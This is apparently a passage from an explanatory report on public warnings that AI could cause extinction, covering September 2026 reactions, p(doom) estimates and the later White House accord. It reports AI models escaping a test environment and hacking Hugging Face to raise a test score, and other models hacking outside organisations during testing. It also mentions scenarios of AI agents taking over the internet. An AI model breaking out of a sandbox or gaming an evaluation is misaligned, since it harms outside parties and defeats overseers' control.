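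Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same split. As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not, and they suggested that people may have a finite pool of *attention* instead. Both this study and the British one are evidence against a finite pool of worry, and each involved a researcher who had helped produce the earlier evidence for it, Weber in this study and Whitmarsh in the British one.

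However, Beiser-McGrath (2022), in *COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern*, also followed the same British people over time and found that their concern fell. The findings may differ because the researchers asked different questions. *How is political trust associated with economic and environmental policy prioritization?* cites Beiser-McGrath's work as evidence that Europeans gave the climate lower *priority* between 2019 and 2023, especially during the first wave of COVID-19 and after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A person can think climate change is as serious as ever and still want the government to deal with a pandemic first. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed.

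Other events may have hidden part of the pandemic's effect in Britain. The school climate strikes, the Extinction Rebellion protests and the Australian wildfires all happened between Evensen and colleagues' two surveys, and they could have raised concern about climate change while the pandemic lowered it. Evensen and colleagues doubted that these events could have offset something as overwhelming as COVID-19, and people who had heard of the events changed their views no more than people who hadn't.

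If AI follows the same pattern as COVID-19, warnings of extinction are more likely to displace news stories and conversations about present harms than to make people stop caring about them. The effect should be much smaller than that of COVID-19, which appeared in 1.5 percent of British tweets, whereas few people search online for "AI extinction". But concern about chatbots or biased software is newer and may be easier to dislodge than concern about climate change, which Evensen and colleagues think has become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worries.

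### Has AI pushed aside climate change, war or pandemics?

Hardly anyone has directly tested whether talk of extinction by AI takes attention from other problems. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants how important other societal issues were, which is the right sort of question, but they don't report the answers in their main article.

YouGov's British polls offer a rough check on this question. Between 2022 and 2023, AI rose sharply on the list of likely causes of extinction, while climate change fell by only four points and pandemics barely changed. Most people hadn't used all the choices they were allowed, so they could add AI without dropping anything. Some may have replaced climate change with AI, but the invasion of Ukraine could explain that small fall equally well.

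AI is very unlikely to have displaced other issues among voters, because so few name it as a top issue without being prompted. If other issues have drawn voters' attention away from climate change and nuclear war, they are much more likely to be prices and health care.

Small fields that depend on a few donors are more exposed to losing money to AI safety. The MacArthur Foundation's exit from nuclear security is weak evidence of this, because the foundation announced it in 2021, two years before warnings of extinction by AI became big news. Stronger evidence would be a donor who cut a nuclear or climate programme and gave the money to AI safety. Officials who handle both arms control and AI might also be short of time, and the only way to find out is to look at their diaries.

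### Crowding out in the other direction

If attention is limited, concern about deepfakes and climate change could equally crowd out concern about extinction by AI. Richards and colleagues deny this. They write that giving priority to extinction may weaken work on known harms, but add, "The converse is not true."

Their own reasoning doesn't support such a one-sided conclusion. If a parliament can pass only a few technology laws a year, a deepfake law takes up one of those places just as a law about superintelligence would. The conclusion would hold if work on present harms also made extinction less likely, but work on extinction did nothing about present harms. They do argue that defences against today's AI scams would help against a manipulative superintelligence. But they also say that research into existential risk is likely to bring immediate benefits, such as detecting unintended manipulative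 behaviour.

The clearest example of extinction losing attention comes from diplomacy. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025) describes how the international AI conferences of 2023 and 2024 concentrated on safety, and how policymakers then moved away from existential risk at the Paris summit of 2025. The article calls this "all to the good" for now, because resources are limited and other AI risks are more urgent, but says policymakers should still understand the long-term danger. The shift doesn't show that concern about bias or jobs replaced existential risk, since a government that mainly wanted AI investment would have had its own reasons to drop the subject.

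Private donations don't support the reverse claim, that talk of other problems takes attention from extinction by AI. Donations to AI safety have multiplied while present harms were constantly in the news. Polls in which people rank climate change far above AI don't support the claim either. They measure what people believe, and people who had never heard of climate change might not have worried about AI instead.

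Hoes and Gilardi could also have tested whether reading about immediate harms makes people less concerned about extinction, because one of their groups read only about those harms. They don't report the answer in their main article. Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about jobs did better than messages about extinction, but they didn't check whether reading about jobs lowered people's fear of extinction. It might even raise that fear, since the extinction headlines in the February experiment made people rate AI as more capable of immediate harm.

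## How have public warnings that AI could kill everyone been received?

Until September 2026, warnings that AI could kill everyone usually got a few days of headlines and some cautious interest from governments. Then Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a post on X that drew more than 100 million views within days. Members of Congress from both parties demanded action, and leaders of four big AI companies agreed that development should slow down. By the end of the month the White House had signed a voluntary safety agreement with six companies. But the government had begun work on voluntary rules months before Coxon's post, and it still wanted AI to advance quickly.

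### From Hawking to a proposed ban

In October 2014 Elon Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that with AI "we are summoning the demon". Two months later the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". Journalists eagerly reported both remarks, but many AI researchers thought them silly. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Both men were easy to dismiss as outsiders because Hawking studied black holes and Musk ran car and rocket companies.

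In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. CNN complained that news organisations mostly treated it as "just another headline", and that some large ones left it off their home pages. Politicians gave it more attention. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said the day after its release that the government was looking at the question very carefully. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in a speech that September. Yann LeCun replied that superhuman AI could hardly top a list of existential risks when it didn't exist yet, and other critics argued that such warnings were a distraction.

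In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement, as did Prince Harry, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not. The range of signatories showed that the worry had spread well beyond computer science, but no major government adopted the ban.

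### September 2026 in order

The September warnings followed several incidents that summer. In July, OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the models were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, and the breach led OpenAI to pause its own training. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked three other organisations during testing. On 28 July, staff of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

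On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands how serious the stakes are. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes companies that wanted governments or rivals to impose a restraint they felt unable to adopt alone.

Coxon resigned on Tuesday 8 September. The Wall Street Journal reported it that evening, and he posted on X within 20 minutes. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model absorbs vast amounts of data, mostly at OpenAI and then for about four months at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

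Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, wrote that night that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, or making its goals match what people want. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on overseeing AI systems that are hard for people to check, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could come in the next few years. He also said that more senior employees were generally more worried.

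By Wednesday, members of Congress from both parties were responding. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused AI companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first", and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, called for a special session of Congress. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually stresses beating China, called the risk "scary as hell". However, of the 22 governors, senators and representatives who answered the post with calls for regulation, only three were Republicans, according to a count cited by The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet.

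Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation the same day. He had previously led alignment research at OpenAI and headed safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) notes that he had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and turn out safe. He now saw a "meaningful risk" that people would irreversibly lose control of it in the very near term, and wrote that most people could die.

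The Pentagon rejected the warning on Thursday. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, told a defence conference that it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop". He thought the free market, cooperation within the industry and contact with government could reduce the harms.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the leaders of four companies endorsed slower AI development within nine hours on Saturday 12 September. At 10 a.m., Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet in six to twelve months. An hour later, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12.30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so at 7 p.m.

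President Trump dismissed such warnings on Sunday, saying that "very negative forces" were bringing up things that "won't happen" and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

### What a 10 percent chance meant

Much of the public shock came from p(doom) estimates, which AI researchers have exchanged for years. A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to AI causing extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Most of the figures below come from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Coxon's comes from Veiga (2026), *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*.

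| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | 10% | Human extinction | Next decade |
| Evan Hubinger | Above 10% | Human extinction | Next decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% to 20% | Human extinction | None given |
| Elon Musk | As high as 20% | AI catastrophe | None given |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |

Amodei's figure is the highest, but it isn't necessarily the most pessimistic, because things could go really badly without everyone dying. Hubinger's is more alarming than it looks because it covers only a short period, yet is more than 26 times the superforecasters' 0.38 percent for the whole period to 2100. Reporters also blur the difference between extinction and other bad outcomes. Fortune describes the same 10 to 20 percent from Hinton as the odds of an "AI-driven catastrophe", which is a wider category than extinction.

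Axios compares Hubinger's statement to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison explains why people were horrified, but AI researchers often use "10 percent" to mean that they are very unsure and can't rule the outcome out. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 independent experts helped write, calls the likelihood of losing control "unusually ambiguous", as quoted by Veiga. The report found early signs of some of the relevant abilities in current systems, but not at levels that would make loss of control possible.

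Readers could correctly conclude that nobody knows the probability that AI will kill everyone, but that uncertainty is not very reassuring. A company that can't say whether its product has a 1 percent or a 20 percent chance of killing everyone still has to explain the risk.

### Alarm, suspicion and demands for proof

Many people believed the warning. Hinton told the BBC that a 10 percent risk of extinction seemed "a not unreasonable estimate", and the country singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously. Some politicians wanted to go further than Coxon, who had written that preventing a global race "may require" costly steps such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, called for shutting down the companies' dangerous models and pushing out the executives responsible. Hubinger tried to correct one misunderstanding,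 explaining that he thought the risk from present models was low and that he feared a superintelligence that might arise once AI systems began to improve themselves.

Others suspected the warning was marketing. Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public, and The Daily Wire called the episode "an op". It argued that a product that might end the world sounds powerful, and that a frightened public will accept rules only the biggest companies can meet. It also noted that three groups campaigning for AI rules had reposted Coxon's post within 15 minutes, and that all three had received money on the advice of a fund that works with Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. Coxon wrote in the post that it was "not a marketing stunt", and he told Fox News that he had not coordinated his resignation with anyone. He also left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. The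 Daily Wire replied that nobody knows what he still owns in OpenAI.

The warnings seem unlikely to have been advertising, since they gave David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, a reason to demand a halt to Anthropic's share sale until someone had investigated the claims. Campaigners who work on AI policy full time can also find a Wall Street Journal exclusive within 15 minutes without any help.

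The suspicion about regulation is harder to answer, because strict rules could favour large companies even if every warning is sincere. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had the lawyers and security teams for a complicated certification process, while start-ups would struggle with one. Amodei said in August, according to Fortune (2026), that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down the leading companies. People can check this claim by reading the proposals, without guessing at motives. For instance, a rule that applied only above a very high level of computing power would exempt most start-ups.

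Other critics assume the warnings are sincere and accuse the people making them of hypocrisy for building AI anyway. A September edition of Axios' *Behind the Curtain* observed that companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up AI will sound like hypocrites when they warn about it. Marks answered that developers continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think less responsible rivals would otherwise build powerful AI first. Amodei similarly argued that holding back would leave AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

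Marks was unusually frank about the money. The argument about rivals is weaker than it sounds, because every company can use it to justify the race that each says it fears. A mutual slowdown would remove that excuse, which is one reason to treat the endorsements of 12 September as a real change of position, at least on paper.

Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* argues that Amodei's policy of passing transparency laws first and binding rules later would, on his own timeline, bring the binding rules too late. California passed its transparency law, SB 53, nearly three years after ChatGPT came out, and Amodei expected "powerful AI" within one or two years. He partly conceded the point in his September essay, writing that he had become convinced that the risks required "even more prudence".

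Some people thought the warnings were hysteria. Perry Metzger chairs the Alliance for the Future, a group that wants to limit AI regulation. In *Anthropic researchers warn AI could 'kill all humans' within a decade*, Cove quotes him as saying of people who make such warnings, "they're nuts." Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, called the arguments "sci-fi" in ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) and thought they helped AI companies recruit a certain kind of employee. Gary Marcus said he knew of no realistic way for AI to kill all humans.

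Coxon admitted that this was a weak point, writing that he needed to "work on" explaining how AI would end humanity and that specific scenarios were very difficult to convey. The Daily Wire argued that most critical infrastructure has no physical connection to the internet, so hacking a website is very different from hacking a nuclear plant. That's a fair point about Hugging Face, but the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010 despite that kind of separation. RAND's researchers began with doubts like Marcus's but could not rule out an engineered disease.

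Amodei had asked months earlier for a "sober, fact-based" discussion. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) says that AI may not advance nearly as fast as he imagines and that some or all of the risks may never appear. Coxon's defence was that executives already toned down their fears to sound sensible in the press, and that people would be more alarmed if they heard the private conversations.

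Some journalists complained that Coxon had offered nothing to act on. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, pointed out that Coxon named no project to stop, no executive who should resign and no new law. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said he had revealed nothing about either company that wasn't already public.

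They were right about the evidence but less so about the action. Coxon did mention a temporary ban and ask researchers still at the companies to demand different conditions. More detailed plans also existed. In July the AI Futures Project, a research non-profit, had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

Four days after Coxon's post, Amodei's essay set out a plan of its own, which ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) summarises. Outside evaluators would get desks, access badges and company laptops so that they could watch safety practices from the inside, and Anthropic committed itself to this at once. The leading companies would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Governments, including China's, would try for three agreements, each harder to reach than the one before:

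- a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons
- testing of models before release, perhaps through a global standards body
- a "speed limit" on AI systems that build better versions of themselves

Amodei also said the plan's main weakness is that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because beyond that Chinese projects would overtake them. ABC News cites the profit motive and Trump's opposition as further obstacles.

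### Why did this post spread?

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four earlier resignations or mass statements since 2023, several by people much more senior than Coxon. He thinks the main difference was anger about data centres, which had turned the public against the industry before Coxon spoke out. Forlini gives more weight to the Hugging Face incident, which showed people what an out-of-control AI system might look like. The table tests both explanations, mostly with Lichtenberg's figures, though Coxon's total is a slightly later one from Forlini.

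| Warning | Views on X | Main message | Public opinion on data centres | After the July hacks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike leaves OpenAI, May 2024 | 6.1 million | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | Hardly an issue | No |
| Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic, February 2026 | About 1 million in two days | "The world is in peril" | Turning against them | No |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | No figure | Government should prepare tools for slowing AI | Majority opposed | Yes |
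| Coxon leaves Anthropic, September 2026 | Over 150 million | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Majority opposed | Yes |

The public was angry. By September, at least 71 percent of Americans opposed a data centre in their own area, according to polls by Gallup and by The Economist and YouGov. But Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning and got fewer views than Leike had two years earlier. The July statement is a better test because it came when opposition to data centres was already high and the hacks were fresh news. It had far more important signatories, yet it caused much less of a stir. Anger and incidents may both have been necessary for a warning to get that much attention, but together they weren't enough.

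What Coxon said probably mattered too. He said that AI could kill the reader, and roughly when. Leike's post, which Lichtenberg wrongly calls "nearly identical", complained about a company's priorities, and the July statement asked for policy tools. Anthropic's head of alignment science then agreed with Coxon while still working there, which Axios judged made the warning "vastly more explosive". Hinton had also spoken plainly about catastrophe in 2023, but he had left Google by then, and no serving head of safety research at a leading company backed him up in such blunt terms.

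The timing also helped, because Congress was eight weeks from an election. Politicians had a reason to respond quickly, and each response gave journalists another story. Coxon also had a newspaper exclusive and a round of television interviews, which can reach people who never use X.

Luck is an alternative to all of these explanations. Lichtenberg describes what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible, so more people repeat it. Something as trivial as which accounts share a post first can start one. Cascades can spread true claims as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether he was right. The problem with this explanation is that it would fit just as well if Sharma's post had taken off instead.

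A handful of cases can't separate these causes. Hour-by-hour figures from X would help by showing whether the post was already spreading fast before Hubinger replied. X counts a view each time a post appears on someone's screen, so the 150 million views came from fewer than 150 million people, some of whom scrolled straight past.

### Whom do people believe?

Company heads know the most about their own unreleased models and can slow them down, but they also have the most to gain from how the public sees those models. Amodei conceded in August that the industry had a trust problem. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) quotes him saying people worry that companies or governments are "cooking up some new way to screw them over". Harici's *US public trust in artificial intelligence drops* reports that 31 percent of Americans in the 2026 Bentley University and Gallup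 survey did not trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly. Gallup (2026) found that young adults in particular had become more sceptical.

Departing staff have inside knowledge, and Coxon gave up money to speak. But a junior researcher sees only part of a company. Coxon could report what his colleagues believed, and Hubinger and Marks confirmed his account, but that doesn't show the belief is correct. Staff who stay, as those two did, risk their careers by speaking bluntly, though they still own shares in the company.

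Independent scientists might seem best placed to deliver these warnings. Hinton left Google so he could speak freely. In a survey by Fathom (2025), an organisation that works on AI governance, 56 percent of Americans trusted independent experts to govern AI, compared with 50 percent for technology companies and 35 percent for the federal government. Gallup has also found majority support for having independent experts test AI systems.

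The word "independent" seems to matter a lot, however. Researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center found between 2023 and 2025 that Americans trusted AI scientists less than climate scientists or scientists in general. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* reports that the main reason was a fear that AI research was having dangerous unintended consequences. An AI scientist who warns of extinction is therefore in an awkward position, because the warning confirms the fear behind this distrust. Christiano's position was awkward for another reason. He gave his warning as he joined the board of an AI company's foundation, which put him where he might reduce the danger but also made him less independent.

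Elected leaders have the authority to act but usually no special knowledge of AI, and their reactions tend to follow interests they already had. Democrats could use the warning against an administration friendly to the industry, and Trump wanted to stay ahead of China. Michael wasn't neutral when he rejected the warning, because the Pentagon was in a legal dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of its models. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that by then he had moved about 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified AI work elsewhere. Voters' loyalties probably shape whom they listen to. A survey of 2,519 adults by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that AI itself was not a polarised issue in October 2025, but that Republicans and Democrats differed in how far they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests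 in mind.

Pope Leo XIV is popular and has no financial or electoral interest in the AI debate. Ranked Brief's *America Uses AI But Doesn't Trust It* cites an NBC News poll in which voters with a positive view of him outnumbered those with a negative view by 34 percentage points. Trump's balance was minus 12 and AI's was minus 20. Voters who like the pope may not trust his judgement about computers, however. Leo devoted his first encyclical, in May 2026, to protecting the human person in the age of AI, and Fox News reports that he has called for strong oversight. On 30 October he told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human control, according to Catholic World News. His concern is mainly with dignity and responsibility, so he lends moral weight to the case for regulation but adds no evidence about the odds of extinction.

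None of these surveys asked whether people believed Coxon, Hubinger or Amodei about extinction. A pollster could find out by showing several groups the same warning and naming a different speaker to each.

### What followed the warnings

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed a voluntary agreement that the administration calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its main subjects as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) also mentions protections against AI systems getting into places they shouldn't, and a planned ten-person board to oversee AI safety. At the same event Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns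 day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord came three weeks after Coxon's post, but the administration was already moving in this direction, so the post may not have led to it. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) describes an executive order of 2 June that asked companies to give the government early access to their models for voluntary review. Officials had set up a review process by early August. On 9 September a coalition of advocates was already urging the president to publish the framework behind that process, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

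The summer's hacks are a more likely cause of some of the accord's contents, especially the protections against unintended access. They had alarmed politicians before Coxon did. On 3 September, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws called such behaviour a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders had also proposed banning superintelligence before the post appeared.

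Most Americans already wanted more regulation well before September. In a survey from February and March 2026 by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

Still, the warnings probably had some effect. On 13 September Trump played down the need for the government to check AI development, and 16 days later he hosted a signing ceremony about AI safety. Independent audits also resemble the outside evaluators that Amodei proposed after Coxon's post and before Trump dismissed it. Most plausibly, the hacks and the existing framework made some kind of agreement likely, and the uproar made it come sooner and with more ceremony. The agreement doesn't include a slower pace, which is what Coxon and Amodei most wanted.

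It is also unclear whether Coxon's post led OpenAI to put off its share sale. According to Berkowitz, Altman said in an interview three days after the post that the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. But the Hugging Face breach had already led OpenAI to pause its training, and by late July Altman was talking about slowing down, so the post may have had little effect on the decision.

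Coxon's post may have made it easier for other employees to speak, as Forlini had hoped. Julie Steele, who works on safety at OpenAI, wrote in a personal capacity that the industry needed to slow down, according to The Next Web. Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

The post probably didn't cause their fear, though. In July Axios had already quoted Leo Gao of OpenAI comparing the rapid self-improvement of AI to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". Staff also work with models weeks before the public sees them, as Axios pointed out in September, so they may be reacting to progress outsiders can't yet check. Marks wrote on the night of the resignation that many of the staff "desperately want to slow down".
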